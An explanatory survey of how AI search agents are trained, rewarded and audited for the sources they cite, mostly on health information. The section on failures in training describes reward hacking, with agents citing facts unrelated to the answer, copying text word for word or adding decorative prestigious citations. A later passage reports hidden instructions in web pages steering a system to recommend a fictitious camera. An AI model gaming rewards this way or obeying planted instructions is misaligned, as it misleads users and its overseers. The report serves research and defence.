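Here U is a prompt with two conflicting records, R is the same prompt with one record repeated, and f_t and f_s are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the two possible answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on ordinary prompts. The second compares the student's answer when the record is repeated with the teacher's answer when it is not.

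Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 60%. If the student is given the social media record twice and gives that answer only 20%, the divergence in the second term is 0.38. If the student gives it 55%, the divergence is 0.005. Training therefore pushes the student to answer as if the second copy weren't there.

The researchers trained the student on 1,500 conflicts about 12 invented entities, using newspapers and private individuals as sources. They then trained it for 200 more steps with only the first term, to preserve the original preferences. They tested it on the other 361 entities, with government and social media sources that were absent from its training.

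| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government without repetition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.55 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

In the first comparison, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its preference for government sources. The researchers also gave the trained model a prompt to consider credibility, so the training alone may have achieved somewhat less. They tested only one small model, and again used only exact copies.

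The student is trained to match the teacher's answers, so nobody has to know which record is true. This also means that the method can't correct the teacher's errors. If the frozen teacher gives newspapers too much weight, the student learns to do the same.

### What raters and rewards have measured

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a model answer to imitate. The model writes several answers to a question, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the size of the push for answer i is its advantage,

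A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / sd(R)

where R_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the group of answers to that question. Only differences within the group matter. If every answer cites a poor source and the reward ignores source quality, nothing pushes the model towards a better one.

In 2021, OpenAI trained WebGPT, a model that could search the web and cite pages, partly on human comparisons of its answers. The citations let raters check whether a reliable source supported a claim without researching it themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that it was difficult to decide what makes a source reliable. It also warned that a capable model might pick sources that raters would find convincing, even if those sources misrepresented the evidence, and reported early signs of this. For GopherCite, in 2022, DeepMind asked raters whether an answer was plausible and whether the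 quoted passage supported it, though a passage from an unreliable page can easily support an answer.

Programs now do most of the scoring. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists many of the rewards in use. The simplest, used by the Search-R1 system, depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference answer. This can still favour good sources indirectly, since they lead to correct answers more often. Another system, R-Search, has an "evidence quality" reward, which is high if a separate model answers the question correctly from the collected evidence. This reward doesn't depend on a source's reputation, but it only works on questions with known answers.

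Agents that write long reports need a more complicated reward. *Dr.Credit* (2026) gives the full formula for one:

R = 0.70 × rubric + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × search + 0.15 × citations + 0.05 × length

A rubric is a list of things a good report on the question should contain, and a language model judges how well the report meets it. The citation score is based 40% on whether references lead to documents that the agent retrieved and 60% on whether those documents support the claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also gives support a weight of 60%, but gives the other 40% to correct formatting.

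Neither citation score depends on the credibility of the source, so citing the supplement seller's page for its false claim about vitamin drops would earn full marks. The rubric might penalise the claim, but only if it covers it.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) does reward its 4-billion-parameter model for its choice of source. The model reads a passage from a research paper with one citation missing, searches an index of papers, and earns the reward if it finds the paper the author cited. This teaches the model to choose sources as scholars do, which should help it avoid inventing references. It would presumably also teach the model any habit scholars have of citing famous papers over lesser-known ones with better evidence.

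### Results for two citing agents

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open research agent that the Allen Institute for AI and several universities trained with rubrics that change during training. A language model first searches for information on each question and bases the rubric on what it finds. As training continues, the language model compares the agent's answers and adds criteria for new strengths and faults. Separate rewards cover format, searching and citations.

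This training raised the agent's score on HealthBench, a test of health conversations graded against human-written criteria, from 38.1 to 52.8. OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research scored 53.8. The citation reward probably contributed little to the gain, since Shao and colleagues got comparable results when they continued one training run with and without it.

A citation reward did make a clear difference for Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*. They trained agents on questions that require a chain of facts, such as identifying a person from clues about their school, employer and home town. A language model breaks each question into single facts. A fact counts only if the agent names the people or things involved, its cited pages support the fact, and the fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts. The total reward is

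R = 0.7 × C + 0.3 × C × F / F_max

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, F is the share of facts that count, and F_max is the highest share in the group. A correct answer with the best evidence gets 1. A correct answer with half as much gets 0.85, and a wrong answer gets nothing, however well the agent cites it.

With a long context, the combined reward beat training on answers alone by an average of 8.0 points for a small model and 6.0 for a larger one across four tests. On questions that every version could answer, training on answers alone reduced the average number of pages the larger agent cited from 3.8 to 3.5, while the combined reward raised it to 4.3. The agents therefore supported more of their reasoning, although the reward did not depend on which websites the support came from.

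### Rewarding stronger medical evidence

Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R³*, put source quality into the reward directly. They used the hierarchy of evidence from evidence-based medicine, which generally places systematic reviews of trials near the top and expert opinion near the bottom. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, assigns each retrieved document a level, e, from 1 for the strongest evidence to 6 for the weakest. The quality reward is

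Q = (1 / D) × Σ_j (7 − e_j)

where D is the number of documents. Three documents at levels 1, 2 and 6 earn 6, 5 and 1 points, for an average of 4.

The researchers apply this quality reward in the middle stage of training, after the model has practised medical reasoning. They add it to rewards for format, correct answers, and the share of facts in the reasoning that came from retrieved documents. In the last stage, they reward only format and correct answers.

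Without the quality reward, the average score of Qwen2.5 7B across a set of medical tests fell from 56.0 to 54.2, which is modest evidence that the reward helps. The model searched only research papers, Wikipedia entries, medical books and clinical guidelines, so the result doesn't show that it learned to recognise poor websites, for example by choosing a health service over a supplement seller.

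An advantage of grading the kind of evidence instead of the publisher is that a careful trial from a little-known hospital gets the same level as one from a famous hospital. The drawback is that the level depends on the type of study, so a badly run trial may outrank a careful observational study.

### Failures in training

Reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted, has already happened with citation rewards. When Zhang and colleagues removed the requirement that facts connect to the answer, their agents learned to find people and things that fitted single clues but had nothing to do with the answer. Accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

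Rewarding well-cited facts in wrong answers did even more damage. Accuracy dropped to 13.3%, below the 14.1% from before reinforcement learning. This happened because the advantage depends on how an answer's score compares with its group's average. If nearly all the answers in a group are wrong, a wrong answer with good citations scores above that average, so training makes it more likely.

Shao and colleagues describe another hack, in which an agent copies retrieved text word for word because a copied sentence is certain to match its source. Their changing rubrics can add a penalty for this. They also found that higher reward during training didn't always mean better test results. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own grader, which gave exactly the right verdict 83.9% of the time. A rising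 reward shows that the model is fitting the grader, which may include fitting its mistakes, so an independent judge has to confirm any improvement.

Training can also make a model rely more on credibility labels, even when the labels are not part of the reward. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, gave models claims with evidence from several sources, each labelled as high, medium, low or unknown trust. The models could call a claim supported, refuted or undecided for lack of information. The researchers then swapped the high and low labels without changing the text or the sources' names, and counted how often a confident verdict changed.

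A trained model received the claim that US immigration authorities had removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two figures from ice.gov, 5,396 and 5,872. The model classified the claim as supported when the figures were labeled high-trust, but as lacking enough information when the same figures were labeled low-trust.

In the main test, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3 8B's rate of changed verdicts from 10.5% to 15.0%. The reward covered only format, correct verdicts and citing the right evidence. Su and colleagues point out that every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false, so the model could have learned a shortcut like the one from shop names.

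But the pattern of changes only partly fits that explanation. A model that had learned "low trust means false" should switch more often between "supported" and "refuted", and those reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The whole increase in changed verdicts came from changes to or from "not enough information". The model's overall use of that verdict also rose, from 16% of cases before training to 26% after, so part of the increase may reflect a more cautious model. For a parent asking about a medicine, needless caution is usually a less serious error than a reversed answer.

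### Failures to expect

Another plausible problem, which these experiments don't demonstrate, is that human raters will reward familiar names. Raters have little time per answer, and a citation to a famous hospital looks reassuring. The annotators in Ge and colleagues' study trusted most of the misleading outlets with known poor records, so people's impressions of sources can be unreliable. If raters choose the winning answer based on such impressions, the model will learn them.

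A reward for quality could also measure only the markers of quality, because a program that grades evidence has to work from the text. A supplement company can call its page a "systematic review of clinical trials" as easily as it can add a doctor's name. An agent might also learn to put "systematic review" into every search, because this raises the average evidence grade of its documents even when they barely address the question. Lu and colleagues' rewards for correct answers and for using the documents should discourage this, but their collection contained no pages written to deceive the grader.

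Decorative citation would be the hardest failure for readers to notice. Suppose an agent takes its advice from a forum thread and then adds a link to a national health service. If the reward includes points for prestigious sources, the link raises the score without changing the advice. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages per answer, as a precaution against agents collecting rewards by citing huge numbers of them. This limit wouldn't stop an agent from adding one or two prestigious sources.

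### Better training examples

To reduce the model's reliance on labels, Su and colleagues showed it every labelled training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with high and low swapped. The correct verdict stayed the same, so the labels alone could no longer predict it. In Qwen3 4B, this reduced the share of verdicts that changed from 8.9% to 7.8% in the main test, and clearly reduced it in four of six settings. The model kept its accuracy and still lowered its confidence when trust labels fell. However, the method did not reduce reversals, and its effect on the 8B model was too small to detect. Rewarding the model for giving the same verdict both times, without the paired training, didn't help in the main test.

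Su and colleagues want the text alone to decide the verdict, while trust labels affect only the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence. Pan and colleagues instead trained their models to use the labels to help decide the answer. The first approach suits cases where all the sources agree, since a lower trust label should then make the model less confident but is no reason to call the claim false. The second suits cases where two equally plausible texts contradict each other, since the sources' records are then legitimate evidence about which one is right. Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible, but their paired training applies the same rule to both cases.

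A developer can also include conflicts in which the weaker source is right. Suppose that in 1,000 real disagreements between official pages and blogs, the official page is right in 800. A model that always follows the official page scores 80% overall but zero on the other 200. Reporting the score on those 200 separately shows whether a model relies on this shortcut. Each of these cases also needs a clue that a careful reader could use, such as a recent recall notice, because otherwise the model can do little but guess.

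Balanced examples, like those with the invented shops, would keep the model from learning which source is usually right, but the developer could supply that information in a label based on each source's measured record. Labels are also easy to change. When the CDC reversed its page on vaccines and autism, a system with labels would have needed a new label for one topic, whereas a model that stored its trust in the CDC in its weights might have needed retraining.

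### Rewarding support and credibility together

A reward that includes credibility should multiply it by support instead of adding the two. For example, if an answer says that paracetamol can help a child who is distressed by a fever, the developer would give each citation a credibility between 0 and 1 and a support score of 0 or 1, then multiply the two.

| Page cited | Credibility | Support | Sum | Product |
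|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health service page on fever | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Parenting blog with the same advice | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Health service page on flu vaccines | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the reward adds up the sums for all citations, linking to the irrelevant flu page earns another 0.9. If it adds up the products instead, the link earns nothing. Averaging the products penalizes the link, because adding the flu page to the fever page halves the score from 0.9 to 0.45. The developer can then multiply the average by whether the answer is correct, as Zhang and colleagues do, so that good citations never make up for a wrong answer.

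*Dr.Credit* already has a penalty of this kind for support. Its score for each claim is the harmonic mean of two numbers: how well all the cited sources together support the claim, and the share of them that support it individually. A claim with one fully supporting citation scores 1. Adding two irrelevant ones leaves the combined support at 1 but cuts the share to a third, so the score falls to

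2 × 1 × (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5

These rewards would discourage an agent from citing a prestigious page that doesn't support the claim, but not from citing one that supports it and played no part in the answer. For example, an agent could copy advice from a forum and then cite a health service page that gives the same advice. *SOAR* (2026) comes closer to addressing this, because its agents have to declare which source their evidence came from, and part of the reward depends on whether the declaration matches the evidence collected. But an agent that retrieved both pages could still declare the health service page as its source.

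## How publishers imitate the signs of credibility

Once a search system rewards a sign of credibility, publishers have a reason to add it to their pages, whatever the quality of their information. The sign stays informative only while it is harder to add to a poor page than to a good one.

In the earlier invented example, 80% of accurate pages and 60% of inaccurate ones listed references, so references counted in a page's favour, with a likelihood ratio of 0.75. If the publishers of inaccurate pages raise their use of references to 80%, the ratio becomes 1 and references no longer indicate whether a page is accurate. At 95%, the ratio is 1.19, and references count slightly against a page. The table again assumes that 5.2% of pages are inaccurate. Its last column covers disagreements between two pages where exactly one is right and exactly one has references.

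| Inaccurate pages with references | Chance of error with references | Chance of error without | How often the page with references is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 10% | 73% |
| 80% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 95% | 6% | 1% | 17% |

The change from the first row to the last looks small for a single page, but its effect is severe when two pages disagree. In the last row, a system that still followed the old rule would choose the wrong one about five times in six, because nearly all of the few pages without references would be accurate.

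Publishers of accurate pages could add references too, which would bring the ratio back towards 1, but they often have less reason to. A publisher adds a marker when the gain from a better ranking exceeds the cost. The marker therefore separates good pages from poor ones only if

c_good < g_good  and  c_poor > g_poor

where c is the cost of displaying the marker and g is the gain. Suppose that adding references costs any publisher $50. A better ranking might earn the invented supplement seller $2,000 a year in extra sales, while the public health service sells nothing and earns nothing. The seller adds references and the health service may not bother, so the marker fails both conditions. Giving a marker more weight in the ranking also increases the seller's gain, so the markers that a developer relies on most need to be the hardest to fake.

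Some markers are even easier to fake than to provide honestly. Simon Fraser University's *Fake doctor reviews trusted more than real ones, SFU study finds* (2026) reports that people often found fake reviews of clinicians more trustworthy and helpful than genuine ones. The fake reviews contained richer personal health details, which real patients are reluctant to share in public. A fake reviewer can invent these details without giving up any privacy.

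### What each marker costs to imitate

The table ranks common markers roughly from easiest to hardest to imitate. The last column gives a check that doesn't depend on what the page displays.

| Marker | Difficulty for a page with bad advice | Check outside the page |
|---|---|---|
| Date, disclaimer or copyright notice | Almost none | Stored copies show whether the text changed when the date did |
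| List of references | Minutes of work | A research index shows whether the papers exist, and the papers show whether they support the claims |
| Named author with credentials | Little, if nobody checks | A licensing register, plus confirmation that this person wrote the page |
| Membership of a society, or a published paper | A fee, if the society or journal accepts anyone | Whether established bodies recognise the society or journal |
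| Links from other sites | Money or years of work | Whether the linking sites have separate owners |
| Institutional domain | High, because a registry or institution has to allow it | The registry's records |
| Endorsement by experts who read the page | Very high | The experts' own published list |

Endorsement is the hardest sign of credibility to imitate. A supplement seller that gives bad advice would have to correct it to earn an endorsement, and would then lose the sales that made a better ranking worth having. An endorsement has to be checked against the endorser's own list, since anyone can copy a badge.

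Each outside check also has limits. A licensing register can show that the paediatrician named on a page exists, but not that they have ever seen the page. A research index can show that all the seller's journal articles are genuine, even if none of them tested its vitamin drops. A language model can often catch the second problem by comparing the articles' abstracts with the seller's claims.

Imitators can also create their own endorsers. McGill University's *The Parallel World of Fakery* describes sham professional associations, official-sounding medical boards, predatory journals and pseudo-academic conferences, and notes that chiropractors can call themselves doctors in many jurisdictions. A program that checks only for a title, a society and a publication would accept all of these. A developer can start from a short list of bodies that clinicians already know and accept other endorsers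 only if those bodies recognise them. This makes imitation much harder but delays recognition of new specialist societies.

Appearances can mislead people too. *(Mis)trust among patients seeking unproven stem cell therapies* reports that many of the patients keenest on such treatments took a clinic's quality as a sign of its legitimacy, mentioning prompt care and professional staff. A clinic can provide both without any evidence for its treatment.

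### Writing pages for AI search

Companies now advise publishers on how to get AI systems to cite their pages. This practice is called generative engine optimisation, a term from *GEO* (2023). Its researchers gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question, edited one of the five, and measured how much of the answer's text the model attributed to it, giving more weight to text near the start of the answer. According to Martinez's *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), adding quotations raised the edited page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, and adding references raised it to 24.6%. The experiment did not strictly require these additions to be true.

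The widely repeated claim that such edits raise visibility by "up to 40%" comes from the first increase. Martinez warns that the figure applies only to a page already in the prompt. It doesn't mean that a search is 40% more likely to find the page or that 40% more people will visit it.

Optimisers have kept trying to make pages look trustworthy. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies ten published methods by the signals they target, and six target authority and credibility. It is much less clear whether such edits work. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tests nine methods on six kinds of material, three for answering questions and three for recommending products. Only three of the 54 combinations gave a statistically significant improvement, all for recommending products. The table shows how many places earlier GPT-4o mini cited a page after each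 change, with negative numbers for later citations.

| Change to the page | Web questions | News | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| More authoritative wording | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| References added | 0.03 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Quotations added | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Statistics added | −0.53 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| No edit, but moved to first place in the prompt | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.54 |

Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2023 results to the measures used, since a page can fill more of an answer without being cited earlier. That is probably part of the reason, but the models also seem to matter. *Think Before Writing* (2026) tested simple text edits on the 2023 study's own benchmark with three newer models, and the edits reduced visibility on all three. With Gemini, visibility fell from 8.89% to between 4.62% and 5.62%. A program that optimised features of the whole document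 raised it to 15.35%. Fixed edits seem to stop working on newer models, but a publisher that can keep testing its pages against a model may still find changes that work.

Both of these tests put the edited page straight into the prompt. Martinez describes a test that included the search step, with 171,003 documents. Optimising the body text made pages about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 and cut citations by 6%. A publisher can therefore make a page more persuasive to a model but lose readers because the search finds it less often.

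The largest study of deployed systems also found little benefit from displaying signs of credibility. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers containing 468,037 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. In their main dataset, pages that showed an author had 14.9% more citations than pages that didn't. But among pages on the same website, those with an author had 4.6% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Pages with a section of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations when compared across websites, but 3.4% fewer when compared within the same website. Websites that use such features tend to be cited more for other reasons, so a consultant who compared different websites would wrongly credit the features.

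Among pages on the same website, those whose best paragraph matched users' questions more closely by one standard deviation had 15.5% more citations. When the researchers replayed the questions, every page that ChatGPT cited had first come up in its own search. How often and how high a page came up explained 32% of the differences in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same website, compared with 2.8% for all the page features together. Websites that the model already recommended without searching also had 1.6 times the odds of being cited at the same rank. A new supplement seller or charity can't easily imitate that reputation.

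The questions were commercial, about home internet and business software, and the models were small, so answers to health questions may differ. The systems tested also give little weight to bylines, which leaves publishers with little incentive to imitate such markers. A developer who added a checklist score to the ranking would create that incentive. The lack of reward today is therefore weak evidence of how long the markers would stay informative after that change.

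Competition also limits the gains. When Puerto and colleagues let more publishers use the same method, each gained less, and the gains approached zero once everyone used it. Markers of credibility could lose their value in the same way, so developers need to keep retesting them on new pages.

Publishers can also hide instructions to the model in a page. Martinez describes an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues in which this kind of manipulation raised the rate at which a system recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. Martinez proposes four tests for telling acceptable optimisation from manipulation: the facts stay true, the evidence is genuine, the page contains no hidden commands, and it discloses its commercial purpose without disparaging rivals unfairly. These tests suit edits better than whole pages. The supplement seller could pass by adding real journal articles and an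 honest sponsorship notice, unless the first test also covers claims that were false before the edit.

Systems can defend themselves by treating everything on a retrieved page as information and never as an instruction. They can also compare documents with one another. Martinez reports that GRADA, a method that does this, cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80% with only a small loss of accuracy. Filters that look for promotional writing are riskier, because a small clinic that describes its services honestly may sound much like one that doesn't.

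### Private stem cell clinics

Publishers can profit from imitating credible sources on stem cell treatment because the science is real, the treatments are expensive and the patients are often desperate. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots, published in the BMJ journal *Connections Digital Health & AI*. The researchers asked questions such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease or help with autism or cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto, and collected 5,025 links.

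Businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links, or nearly 1,200. Research institutions accounted for 49.1%, news media for 11.9%, and government and other public institutions for only 3.7%. According to the study, clinics selling unproven stem cell treatments have exaggerated their benefits, played down safety concerns and adopted the language of research. Their pages could score well on a checklist that gives points for references and credentials.

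For-profit providers made up 53% of the links from Meta's Llama, 28% from Gemini, 24% from ChatGPT, 8% from DeepSeek, 4% from Claude and 0.8% from Grok. All six chatbots received the same questions, so the search engine, the ranking or the model must have kept most of the clinics' pages out of some answers, though the comparison doesn't show which. The link counts also don't measure harm directly, because an answer that warns against a clinic may still link to its page.

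Of the links to for-profit businesses, 17.3% went to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autism that has nothing to do with stem cells. The researchers, who had not asked about this therapy, believe the clinics wrote about stem cells purely to appear in searches. That is plausible, although some clinics may have written about them because parents kept asking. Either way, a system can compare a page's topic with what its publisher does, and give a behaviour clinic no special authority on stem cells.

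The problem is older than these chatbots. A stem cell researcher's 2024 blog post, *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far*, complained that Google had for years treated for-profit clinics as experts, often placing them level with or above universities and the US National Institutes of Health. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Could Do More Harm Than Good, Study Warns* reports that in an audit published in BMJ Open, chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and struggled with stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. This may be partly because businesses have plenty to sell on the last three subjects.

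### False advice in a hospital note

A publisher can imitate the format of medical writing as well as its markers of credibility. A *Lancet Digital Health* study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) gives some idea of how much format might matter. Language models accepted the false claim in about 46% of tests with discharge notes and about 9% of tests with social media posts.

HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that the researchers also used 300 simulated cases that physicians had checked. They presented each false claim once in neutral terms and ten times with a different faulty argument each time, more than 3.4 million prompts in all. Appeals to authority raised the overall acceptance rate only from 32% to about 35%. Explicitly saying that an expert agrees seems to add little, at least compared with whether the claim appears in a hospital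 note or on social media.

Part of that gap probably reflects the familiarity of the social media myths. But the hospital notes also had the advantage of being real notes with one false recommendation inserted, so true and specific details surrounded the error. A web page can do the same by placing one wrong dose in ten paragraphs of correct advice. Researchers would need to put the same false claim into both formats to separate the two effects.

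*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* found that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. A developer can reduce the influence of format by extracting each recommendation and checking it separately. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends testing a model's outputs against biomedical knowledge bases. A dose that contradicts a drug reference is then suspect whether it came from a discharge note or a forum.

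### An invented eye condition

Checking against a reference works badly when the reference has no entry. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created such a case by inventing bixonimania, a condition supposedly caused by looking at screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in early 2024 the team released two blog posts and two preprints, or papers that haven't been peer-reviewed. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched.

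The preprints had some of the markers a program would look for, including a named researcher and a university. They also contained obvious warnings, which gave any system that interpreted the text ample reason to reject them. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that the university and its city did not exist and that the lead author's name meant "the Lying Loser". One passage stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

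The case shows that this can happen, but not how often, since neither account gives the number of questions the team asked. When users described only sore, pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after users had ruled those out. Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show how falsehoods enter training data. But the delay was a few months at most, which is short for that, so some chatbots may have found the pages in a web search instead.

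A peer-reviewed paper then cited a preprint and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Independent endorsement is normally the hardest marker to imitate, but here the endorsers apparently hadn't read what they cited. A provenance record, which shows where a claim first appeared and who repeated it, would link the journal article to the preprint so that the two counted as one source. It would also let a system discount the article after the preprint server took down both bixonimania preprints.

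Such records show where a claim came from, not whether it is true. For an unfamiliar condition, a system should also look for evidence that the claim's originator can't supply, such as an entry in a standard disease classification. If it finds none, it can tell the user that the term appears only in two preprints and a few posts. This answer is more useful than a diagnosis and would still be correct if the condition later turned out to be real.

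### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, has produced millions of documents, compared with the four used to spread bixonimania. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It prompted them about each claim with a neutral question, a leading question and a request written as if by someone who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about a third of the 450 responses, and 56 responses linked to the network's articles. NewsGuard concluded that the network was influencing AI systems by flooding the web.

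Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. In their audit of four chatbots, only 5% of responses repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to the network's sites, and most of those flagged the material as unverified or disputed. The researchers attributed these references mainly to data voids, subjects that reliable outlets have barely covered, so a search finds little except the network's pages.

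The two audits conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have pushed and included prompts designed to produce falsehoods, which would raise the rate of repetition. The shares of responses that linked or referred to the network, 12% and 8%, are much closer. Data voids seem the better explanation for ordinary questions, because a network that had shaped the models more generally should have affected their answers on well-covered subjects too. The network still deserves attention, because a publisher can look for data voids and fill them.

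Imitating 150 independent newspapers is cheap if a system trusts each new site a little. A developer can delay that trust by estimating reliability as

w = (c + 10) / (n + 20)

where n is the number of a site's statements that someone has checked and c is the number that were correct. A site with no record starts at 0.5, which gives it a weight of zero in a vote on a yes-or-no question, and 150 such sites together still have a weight of zero. Five correct statements out of five raise w only to 0.60, while 90 out of 100 raise it to 0.83. The constants here are only an illustration, and larger ones would mean a longer wait.

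A patient publisher could still build a good record and then misuse it, so the estimate should give more weight to recent statements. The delay also affects honest newcomers, such as a charity founded during an outbreak. The system can still show the charity's page with a note that the charity is new, and rely on its advice once a separately owned source with a longer record confirms it.

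## Auditing which sources AI systems cite

The companies that run AI search don't publish how their systems choose sources. An outsider can still ask a system thousands of questions, record the pages it cites, and compare them with the pages an ordinary search returns.

### The steps of an audit

A full audit has seven steps, though many researchers stop after the first four:

1. Choose the questions. Trending searches reflect what people are looking for that week, while test questions that come with expert criteria let the auditor grade the answers too.
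2. Collect the answers and their citations over a short period, with the same language, location and device settings throughout.
3. Collect a comparison set, usually the ordinary search results for the same questions. Without one, a poor source might reflect the system's choice or simply what the web offers on that question.
4. Score the cited pages and the comparison pages by the same rules.
5. Check grounding, by splitting each answer into statements and comparing them with the cited pages.
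6. Grade the answers against the expert criteria.
7. Have people repeat a sample of the automatic judgements, and report how often they agree with the program.

The grounding check should also confirm that each source exists, since *When fluency outpaces provenance* cites earlier evaluations that found fabricated references. Even a well-grounded answer can rest on a poor source, as when it accurately repeats the invented supplement seller's page. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes a way to catch this by recording whether the source for each supported statement is credible.

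### Google's answers to 3,611 health questions

Agnoli and colleagues carried out all seven steps on Google's AI Overviews. They took their questions from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing models. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what an answer should include and what it should avoid. An answer might earn seven points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose.

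The researchers kept the English questions about health problems that a medical professional could answer. Over three days, they sent these questions to Google through SerpAPI, a service that automates searches, and saved each overview with the first five ordinary results. They left out videos, which have no page text to score.

Only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results also appeared among the overview's citations, although overviews with citations had 8.5 on average, usually enough to include all five. The Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations, and Britain's National Health Service supplied 3.1% and 1.5%. WebMD and Healthline had larger shares in the overviews, with WebMD rising from 1.4% to 2.0% and Healthline from 1.3% to 1.8%. The US National Institutes of Health had the largest share of both, at about 12%.

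A program then scored the pages on four JAMA benchmarks and two HONcode principles. The effect size in the table is the average difference in score between the two lists for the same question, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. A negative number means the ordinary results scored higher.

| Criterion | Overview citations that met it | Top five results that met it | Effect size |
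|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA authorship | 50% | 50% | 0.00 |
| JAMA attribution | 48% | 49% | −0.06 |
| JAMA disclosure | 32% | 35% | −0.12 |
| JAMA currency | 63% | 65% | −0.09 |
| HONcode authority | 59% | 64% | −0.19 |
| HONcode complementarity | 58% | 59% | −0.02 |

The differences on attribution, disclosure, currency and authority are statistically significant, but with 3,103 questions even a one-point gap can be significant, and the largest gap is five points. Agnoli and colleagues conclude that Google holds its overviews to a lower standard than its ordinary health results. The differences do point that way, but a reader would hardly notice them.

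The scoring program agreed with human coders on 84% of 174 judgements. That figure may be too high, because the pages came from three pilot questions that the researchers had also used to adjust the program's rules. Agreement was 76% on authority, where the gap was largest.

### How much of an answer its citations support

To check grounding, the researchers used HallOumi, a publicly available model that compares a statement with a source text. It found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. Two people then judged 100 statements. HallOumi's results matched theirs for 51 of the 67 statements they considered supported (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and 30 of the 33 they considered unsupported (a specificity of 90.9%), so it missed support more often than it reported support that wasn't there.

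A standard correction uses these two error rates. If p is the true share of supported statements, the program should report

observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The corrected estimate is therefore 56.7%. Its 95% interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%, mostly because the error rates rest on only 100 statements.

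That percentage also leaves out uncited factual statements, which made up 20.8% of everything in the overviews. If those count as unsupported, the share of factual statements with a supporting link falls to about 40%. The 40% figure still excludes statements for which HallOumi found no support but couldn't read every cited page.

Xu and colleagues audited the same product and found support for 89% of claims. Part of the difference comes from how each audit counted support. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages attached to that particular statement. If an overview attaches the wrong one of its eight links to a sentence, the sentence fails the stricter test but can pass the looser one. The stricter test is closer to what a reader experiences when clicking the link beside a sentence. The questions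 also differed, since half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sports.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a program that generates medical questions and checks each statement in a model's answer against its cited sources. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a run with 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

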